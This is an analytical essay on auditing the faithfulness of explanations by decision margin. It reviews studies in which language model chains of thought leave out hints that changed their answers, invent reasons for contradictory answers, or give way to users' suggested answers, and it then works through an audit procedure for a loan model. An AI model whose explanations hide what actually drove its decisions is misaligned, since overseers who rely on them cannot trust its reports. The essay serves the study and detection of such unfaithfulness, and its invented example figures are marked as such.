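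In *LIE TO ME*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models and 498 questions, with more explicit versions of the hints. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to differences in the hints, the scoring and possibly the model version. The measured rate depends heavily on the scoring method. For the same responses, one automatic judge found that models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints citing a professor, while another procedure found 97.3%.

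Both studies leave out every question on which the hint failed to change the answer. This selects for close decisions, as some simple arithmetic shows. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one, in log-probability, before anyone makes the suggestion. This lead is a margin, and the push is the amount of it that the suggestion removes:

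lead after the hint = lead before the hint − push

The model can switch to the hinted answer only if the hint's push is larger than the original answer's lead. A hint with a push of 2 changes an answer that was 1 unit ahead but not one that was 5 units ahead. The hint moves the model equally far on both questions, but the explanation of the easier decision is never checked in a hint test because the answer doesn't change.

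*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models switched to a user's suggested answer more often when they were uncertain. The difference averaged 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and was 70.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions. GPT-5.4 also switched more often to plausible suggestions than to random ones, as expected if a suggestion's effect depends on how strongly the model favors its original answer over the suggested one. In these experiments, the user disagreed with an answer the model had already given, which differs somewhat from including a hint in the question.

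The selection can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models answer 100 close questions and 400 easy ones, and both acknowledge the hint in 40% of the close decisions it changes and 80% of the easy ones.

| Model | Close answers changed | Easy answers changed | Overall acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant to hints | 60 | 40 | 56% |
| Easily influenced | 80 | 240 | 70% |

The easily influenced model looks more faithful, although both models acknowledge hints equally often at each margin. Close questions make up a fifth of the test but 60% of the resistant model's scored explanations. Hints also influenced the models Young tested to different degrees, changing an average of 20.2% of MiniMax-M2.5's answers and 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's.

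The 40% and 80% in this example are invented, but one of Young's results would fit such a gap. Of the hints added as text, claims to have a leaked answer key changed the most answers, about 54%, and models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of those cases. Reminders of a supposed earlier answer changed only about 11%, and models acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of those cases. A weak hint can change only close decisions, so the lower acknowledgment rate might mean that models are less open about hints on close decisions. But the difference may have other causes. Young suggests that safety training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, such as the use of a leaked answer key.

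Random variation is another problem on close decisions. A model that is nearly split between two answers may switch to the hinted one by chance. The test would then count its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint didn't cause the switch. Young reduced this risk by turning off random sampling, although online services can still return different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should account for this variation instead of relying on single runs.

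Repeated runs could also reduce the selection effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks at how hints shift the distribution of a model's answers. If a hint raises the hinted answer from 2% of runs to 20%, it has clearly had an effect, even though the model's usual answer is the same. A test based on such shifts could include easy decisions that a hint affects but doesn't overturn.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, even when the hint clearly affected the model's answer. For example, the hint might lead the model to consider an argument that it then reports accurately.

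### Contradictory answers without hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no hints. They asked models to compare two things, for example whether one film came out later than another, and then asked the same question in reverse. The 4,834 pairs of questions compared things with similar values, which should make close decisions more common than in a random set.

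The researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had the lowest, 0.04%, or two pairs.

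In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to compare the locations of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs and cited their hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Both questions depend on the same geographical fact, but the decision was much closer under the second wording, so an auditor would have to measure the margin for the exact wording the model received.

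The test doesn't capture the most evenly balanced decisions. If a model answers both versions of a question correctly half the time, its accuracy doesn't differ between them, so the pair never counts as unfaithful, whatever reasons the model gives. The test also had no comparison group of questions with widely different values, so these rates don't show whether explanations are worse for close comparisons.

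Requiring an answer may cause some of the unfaithful reasoning. With a short thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information. With the longest budget, it answered some of those questions and made up reasons, so its unfaithfulness rate rose slightly. Letting models answer "N/A" slightly lowered the rate for most of them. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some contradictions may not be signs of unfaithfulness, because changing the wording could lead a model to recall different facts. Each chain of thought might then accurately report what the model relied on.

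### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The score is

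normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, a normalised gain of 34.7% (9.55 of a possible 27.50 points). Normalised gains ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

Much of this gain doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The original explanations produced a larger gain in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. These differences are stronger evidence than the total gain that models report something about their own decisions that outsiders can't infer.

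Explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to predict too often that the second answer would differ from the first. When the answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time without an explanation and 12–20% with one. Some of this improvement could occur simply because a confident-sounding explanation makes a predictor expect the same answer again. That would help less on close decisions, where small differences between cases are more likely to change the answer.

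Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. They report the rate of such explanations for ten models. It ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4% and GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. Their definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may not have misled anyone.

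In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. With four deaths either way, the decision may have been close, or the model may have had a firm preference for saving women that it didn't mention. The two answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

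A model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly, however faithful its explanations are. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guessed each model's most common answer.

| Model | Measured gain | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

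Inconsistent answers account for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's, so most of the shortfall has another cause. But these are averages, and the highest possible score would be much lower for close decisions. Suppose a model gives its most common answer only 55% of the time on close decisions, so predictors can be right at most 55% of the time. If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 50% to 54%, the normalised gain is only 8%, although accuracy has risen by four fifths of the possible amount. Comparing close and easy decisions on this score would require calculating the highest possible score separately for each group.

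A model also gets no credit under this score for admitting that it had no reason to prefer one answer. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". That may be a faithful account of a very close decision, but it doesn't help anyone predict the model's next answer.

### Sorting explanations by the model's stated confidence

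Mayne and colleagues also come closest to comparing self-explanations by margin. They asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer as high, medium or low, and calculated how much its explanations helped at each level. The normalised gains in the table follow from their accuracy figures.

| Stated confidence | Share of predictions | Predictors' accuracy without, then with, the explanation | Normalised gain | Model's answers that were correct |
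|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 67.4%, 79.4% | 37% | 57.3% |
| Medium | 58% | 68.6%, 78.8% | 32% | 58.1% |
| Low | 2% | 59.4%, 63.9% | 11% | 67.8% |

Explanations helped least when the model reported low confidence, yet those answers were correct most often. Sorting the explanations by answer correctness would therefore have given very different results, which is a reason not to use difficulty as a substitute for confidence.

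The low-confidence result is weak evidence about close decisions. Models hardly ever chose "low", and the few that frequently chose it may have given worse explanations at every confidence level. Their answers may also have been less consistent, which would reduce the gain even if the explanations were faithful. A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probability it gives to its answer, so some of these decisions may not have been close.

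Comparing high with medium confidence within each model avoids the first of these problems. Explanations helped more at high confidence for all eight proprietary models, but for only five of the ten open ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. Differences between subjects could still explain this pattern, because the normalised gain across all models was 42.8% on diabetes cases and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. A model that was more often confident about diabetes than about moral dilemmas would show the same pattern even if confidence made no difference within either subject.

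## How to measure faithfulness by decision margin

None of the studies described so far measures faithfulness across the full range of margins, but a lender could do this for its own loan model. Suppose it has 20,000 past loans with known outcomes and runs the model on them as if they were new applications. These records leave out applicants the lender turned down, so they probably include fewer risky applicants than the model scores in use. The model uses 20 features and refuses anyone with a default probability above 0.30, and the explanation software names three reasons for each decision.

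### Threshold, calibration and strata

The auditor starts by recording the threshold in actual use and checking the scores' calibration. Of the applicants scored near 0.30, about 30% should have defaulted. If they didn't, a common correction called Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to loans with known outcomes:

calibrated log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

The correction should be fitted on different loans from the ones it is applied to. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, followed this rule in an audit of small language models that return probabilities instead of text. Platt scaling cut one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.108 to 0.013. A simpler correction with only one number widened another model's gap from 0.093 to 0.144, because that model wrote its probabilities as text and used only a few values.

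With p as the calibrated score and t as the threshold on the same scale,

margin = | ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t)) |

The applicant at 0.31 has a margin of 0.05, and the one at 0.85 has a margin of 2.58. If the lender applies its threshold to the original scores, the auditor has to convert the threshold with the same a and b, so b cancels out and every margin is the original one multiplied by a. Platt scaling can therefore change how many decisions fall within a given distance of the threshold, but not which ones are closest. Log-odds margins are also in the same units as feature effects, so the auditor can see directly whether removing a feature would reverse a decision.

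The auditor could count margins below 0.25 as close, 0.25 to 1 as medium and anything above 1 as wide. At a threshold of 0.30, the close group covers probabilities from 0.25 to about 0.355. These are roughly the decisions an explanation could change if reading it moved a loan officer's estimate by 5 percentage points. Two further groups cover the other concerns: large loans, where mistakes cost most, and confident errors, meaning wrong decisions with a wide margin. To prevent cherry-picking, the auditor should write down the groups, the metric and the methods being compared before calculating any scores.

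### Comparing explanations with random reasons

The auditor measures falls in log-odds because falls in probability depend too much on the starting probability to be compared between strata. Log-odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Delaunay limits probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Moving those limits by a factor of ten in either direction didn't change how the words ranked.

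The scale also needs to be fixed in advance. Delaunay compared SHAP scores calculated from probabilities with SHAP scores calculated from log-odds. On all six decision models, each version scored slightly better when comprehensiveness was measured on its own scale. The differences were not statistically significant, but when two methods score almost the same, the choice of scale could change which one ranks higher.

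A fall of 1.5 units in the log-odds means little unless we know how far they would fall if the explanation had named other features. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) makes this comparison using random sets of words. It keeps only the words that an explanation names, measures how much of the model's original score remains, and repeats the test with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats.

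The same comparison works with removal. The auditor replaces an applicant's three named features with values from a reference profile, records the fall in log-odds, and does the same for 50 random sets of three. Every set starts from the same applicant, so the starting confidence can't change which one wins. (Basu and Chakraborty first divide each score by the effect of removing everything. On some close decisions that divisor is negative, which would turn wins into losses, so the auditor should compare the undivided scores.)

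A baseline drawn from all 20 features would still give higher scores on close decisions. Suppose each feature is worth 0.2 units. On a close decision, ten count towards refusal and ten against it, while on a clear refusal all 20 count towards it. An explanation that names any three features counting towards refusal is equally right in both cases. If ties count as half a win, it scores 0.95 on the close decision and 0.50 on the clear one, because most random sets for the close decision include at least one feature that counts against refusal. Drawing the random sets only from features that support the decision gives 0.50 in both cases. The auditor can identify the supporting features by removing each feature on its own.

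A single explanation's win rate is weak evidence. Basu and Chakraborty calculate the probability of doing at least this well by chance as

p-value = (1 + number of random sets that did at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

A film-review explanation that beats 46 of 50 random sets is described as strongly faithful, but its p-value is 5/51, or 0.098, which is above the usual 5% threshold. An average over a stratum is much more reliable than a single result like this.

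Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets with two attribution methods, for a total of 56 combinations. In 18 of them, the win rate was below 50%, so the explanations did worse than random words. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. In one case, the gradient method picked the word "a" from a review that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, and did worse than every random set. But nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, which may be due to chance, and only two were below 40%. Tabular data may be easier, since SHAP and LIME scored far above random attributions in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*.

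The results also depended heavily on how the researchers removed words. One model's win rate was 86.4% when they deleted the other words and 42.6% when they replaced them with text from other examples. A loan auditor similarly has to choose which values to substitute for an applicant's own. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference at the decision boundary, but they report that the Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a profile well away from it, at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. The auditor could also use values from randomly chosen applicants. If a gap between strata appears with only one kind of replacement, the explanations may not be responsible for it.

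Basu and Chakraborty did not divide their inputs by margin. They write that confidence doesn't predict faithfulness, but they base this on average results for 14 differently worded prompts given to GPT-2, not on individual decisions.

### Rerunning the explanation method

A method can have a low win rate because it measures the wrong thing or because its estimates are noisy. To tell which, the auditor runs the method ten times on each applicant, without retraining the model, and scores every run. The auditor then averages the ten attributions and scores the top three reasons in that average.

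If the averaged reasons score much better than a typical run, noise is the problem, and more samples should help. If all ten runs agree and score badly, the method is stable but unfaithful, and more samples won't help. If the runs produce different reasons that all score well, several features probably matter about equally, so the explanations are unstable but reasonably faithful.

Ten runs should usually be enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that stability estimates for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, although five runs were misleading on one dataset. On two other datasets, SHAP's scores were almost identical every time. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* uses the variation between runs as a noise floor. An auditor can do the same, since a difference between two methods that is smaller than this variation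 isn't worth reporting.

A retrained model may rely on different features, so results from it may not apply to the original model. Hwang and colleagues therefore vary the random seeds of the model and of the explanation method separately.

### Sample size and reweighting

If scores in a stratum have a standard deviation of σ, a 95% interval of plus or minus E requires

n = (1.96 × σ / E)²

With σ = 0.3 and E = 0.05, n is 138.3, so the auditor needs 139 applicants per stratum. A standard deviation of 0.3 is a sensible guess for win rates, because rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29. In the worst case, half the explanations score 0 and half score 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the auditor needs 385 applicants per stratum.

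If 5% of applicants are close decisions, a random sample needs about 2,780 applicants to include 139 close decisions on average. A sample of that size will fall short about half the time, and the auditor would need about 3,200 applicants for a 95% chance of getting enough. The model's scores are already available for all 20,000 loans, so the auditor can instead draw 139 from each of the three margin strata, or 417 in total.

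The plain average of those 417 scores would give close decisions a third of the weight instead of 5%. The auditor corrects this by weighting each score by the number of applicants it represents:

average = (1/N) × Σₕ (Nₕ / nₕ) × (sum of the sampled scores in stratum h)

N is the number of applicants in the test set, Nₕ is the number in stratum h, and nₕ is the number sampled from that stratum. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to estimate the accuracy of image classifiers. If the lender's strata contain 1,000, 5,000 and 14,000 applicants, each sampled close decision represents about 7 applicants, each medium one about 36 and each wide one about 101.

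Oversampling close decisions makes the overall average less precise. If every stratum has the same standard deviation, the average's 95% interval is plus or minus 0.037, compared with 0.029 for a simple random sample of 417. Scoring 254 applicants from the wide stratum instead of 139 would restore the precision of the simple random sample.

Fogliato and colleagues recommend sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, which suits their aim of estimating one overall figure. Here that would yield only 21 close decisions. They also consider Neyman allocation, which samples more heavily from strata that are large or have widely varying scores. It gives the most precise average if the auditor knows how much the scores vary, but can be less precise than simple random sampling if the auditor guesses wrong. *TS-Neyman* (2026) starts with a small pilot sample and updates its estimates of variation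 as results come in. A loan auditor could run a similar pilot to check whether 0.3 is right.

An auditor comparing two methods needs fewer applicants if both methods explain the same ones. If the two methods' scores correlate at 0.8, 56 applicants are enough to measure the difference to within 0.05. With a separate sample for each method, the auditor would need 277 applicants per method.

Averaging several runs per applicant also reduces the number of applicants needed, but increases the total number of runs. If real differences between applicants have a standard deviation of 0.24 and the noise in one run has a standard deviation of 0.18, the combined standard deviation is 0.3. Averaging ten runs per applicant then reduces the requirement from 139 applicants to 94, but raises the number of runs from 139 to 940, so it is worthwhile only if close decisions are scarce.

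Yes-or-no results, such as whether a decision flipped, need a different interval when the group is small. If none of 20 decisions flips, the standard formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that Wilson intervals are reliable on small samples and the standard formula is not. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson intervals, as well as the similar Jeffreys intervals.

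Computing time is rarely an obstacle for a loan model, because scoring 417 applicants against 50 random sets each takes about 21,000 model calls. Language models need more computing time. Delaunay needed over 1,000 calls per input and therefore tested faithfulness on only 100 inputs, fewer than one stratum requires here.

### An example of the results

The figures in this table are invented. They show the average win rates of two explanation methods. Randomly chosen supporting features score 0.50. Rerun agreement is how often two runs on the same applicant give the same top reason.

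| Group | Share of test set | Win rate, A | Win rate, B | Rerun agreement, A | Rerun agreement, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close margin | 5% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 71% | 96% |
| Medium margin | 25% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 84% | 97% |
| Wide margin | 70% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 90% | 98% |
| All applicants, reweighted | 100% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 88% | 98% |
| Large loans | 10% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 86% | 97% |
| Confident errors | 3% | 0.57 | 0.55 | 88% | 97% |

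The last two groups overlap with the margin strata, so the auditor samples them separately and leaves them out of the reweighted average.

A developer who looked only at the average would choose method B, which also does better on large loans. B is more stable than method A in every row, including the close decisions, where it is much less faithful. Its runs nearly always agree on those decisions, so noise doesn't explain the low score and more samples won't raise it.

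A's advantage of 0.16 on 5% of applicants adds 0.008 to its average, while B's advantages elsewhere add 0.040. So A is the better choice only if faithfulness matters more than five times as much on a close decision as on the others. That might be true for a tool for staff who review only borderline applications, but probably not for refusal notices.

The developer could also use both methods, because the software computes the margin before it explains the decision. Using A for close decisions and B for the rest would raise the average to 0.85. But two applicants with nearly identical scores could then get reasons from different methods.

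For a loan officer, the same table shows that method B's reasons for close decisions are only somewhat better than random, so the officer should check them against the application before relying on them. B's reasons for clear decisions look much more reliable, except when the model is wrong, and the officer can't tell in advance when that is. A sensible-looking explanation of a confident refusal is therefore little evidence that the refusal was right. Because the table gives only group averages, an officer with doubts about one applicant should test that applicant's explanation directly.

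The published table should come with the threshold, the calibration method, the reference profile and the rule for replacing features. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices like the reference profile and the replacement rule, and the same is true of a score based on removing features.

### Where the procedure can go wrong

A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for some people. If it overstates the risk of self-employed applicants, some who should be near the threshold will appear to be clear refusals, and the close stratum will leave them out. The auditor may not be able to detect this from past loans if the lender rarely accepted such applicants. The auditor should also calculate margins from the model's probabilities, not from a "confidence" figure supplied by software. Delaunay found that two versions of Ollama, a program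 for running models locally, calculated confidence differently. For the same three probabilities (0.896, 0.061 and 0.043), one formula gives 0.63 and the other 0.84.

If the lender lowers its threshold from 0.30 to 0.25, the close stratum shifts to scores between about 0.21 and 0.30. An auditor who has kept the individual results can regroup them without rerunning the model, as long as each applicant keeps the weight from the original sampling. But about half of the new stratum comes from the old medium one, where the auditor sampled a much smaller share of applicants, so the new stratum may need more applicants. If the reference profile changes with the threshold, the auditor also has to repeat the removals.

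A threshold can also be hard to estimate precisely. Delaunay tested models that detect attempts to hijack an AI system with hidden instructions. One model's detection rate rose from 82% to 99% after Delaunay lowered the threshold until 1% of harmless queries raised an alarm. There were only 150 harmless queries, so that threshold depended on one or two of them.

The mix of applicants also changes, and Dasgupta and colleagues warn that explanation methods may have to change with it. If faithfulness within each stratum has stayed the same, the auditor can update the average using only the new stratum sizes. Otherwise, the auditor needs a new sample.

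With many classes, an input can be close to one alternative and far from the others. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.40. The decision is very close if the runner-up has 0.38, but not if ten other classes have 0.06 each. The log-odds of the top class against all other classes combined are −0.41 in both cases. The logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities is the better measure of margin because it differs between the cases, at 0.05 in the first and 1.90 in the second. Delaunay uses the log-odds against all other classes combined to score explanations, which avoids having to choose a rival class.

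Combining classes causes another error. In one of Delaunay's tests, two of a model's three possible answers counted as the same decision. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 could then give the combined decision a probability of 0.60, but the software reported a confidence of 0.10 because it used only the largest of the three. The auditor should combine the probabilities before measuring the margin.

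Free text often has no decision margin. A summary or a piece of advice, for example, may not involve a decision. If a language model answers a yes-or-no question in prose, the auditor can ask it repeatedly and use the share of "yes" answers to estimate the margin, but this takes many answers. When the true share is 55%, 20 answers estimate it with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 380 answers.

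Developers may also tune their systems to the close stratum once they know auditors check it. They could double the model's log-odds and move the threshold to match, without improving any explanation. Every decision would stay the same, but every margin would double and many awkward cases would leave the stratum. An auditor could reverse this by recalibrating the scores independently.

Manipulating the metric itself is harder to catch. The detectors that Hsia and colleagues used to inflate comprehensiveness on film reviews raised the score for random words more than the score for LIME's words, so LIME's lead shrank from 0.37 to 0.17. A random baseline could expose a detector that reacts to any removal. But if the detector recognised only the removal of LIME's words, the comparison would make LIME look better than it is. Replacing features with values from real applicants makes altered inputs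 harder to recognise. The auditor can also make it harder for a developer to tune to particular cases by drawing a new sample for each audit and keeping the exact cutoffs private until the audit is over.
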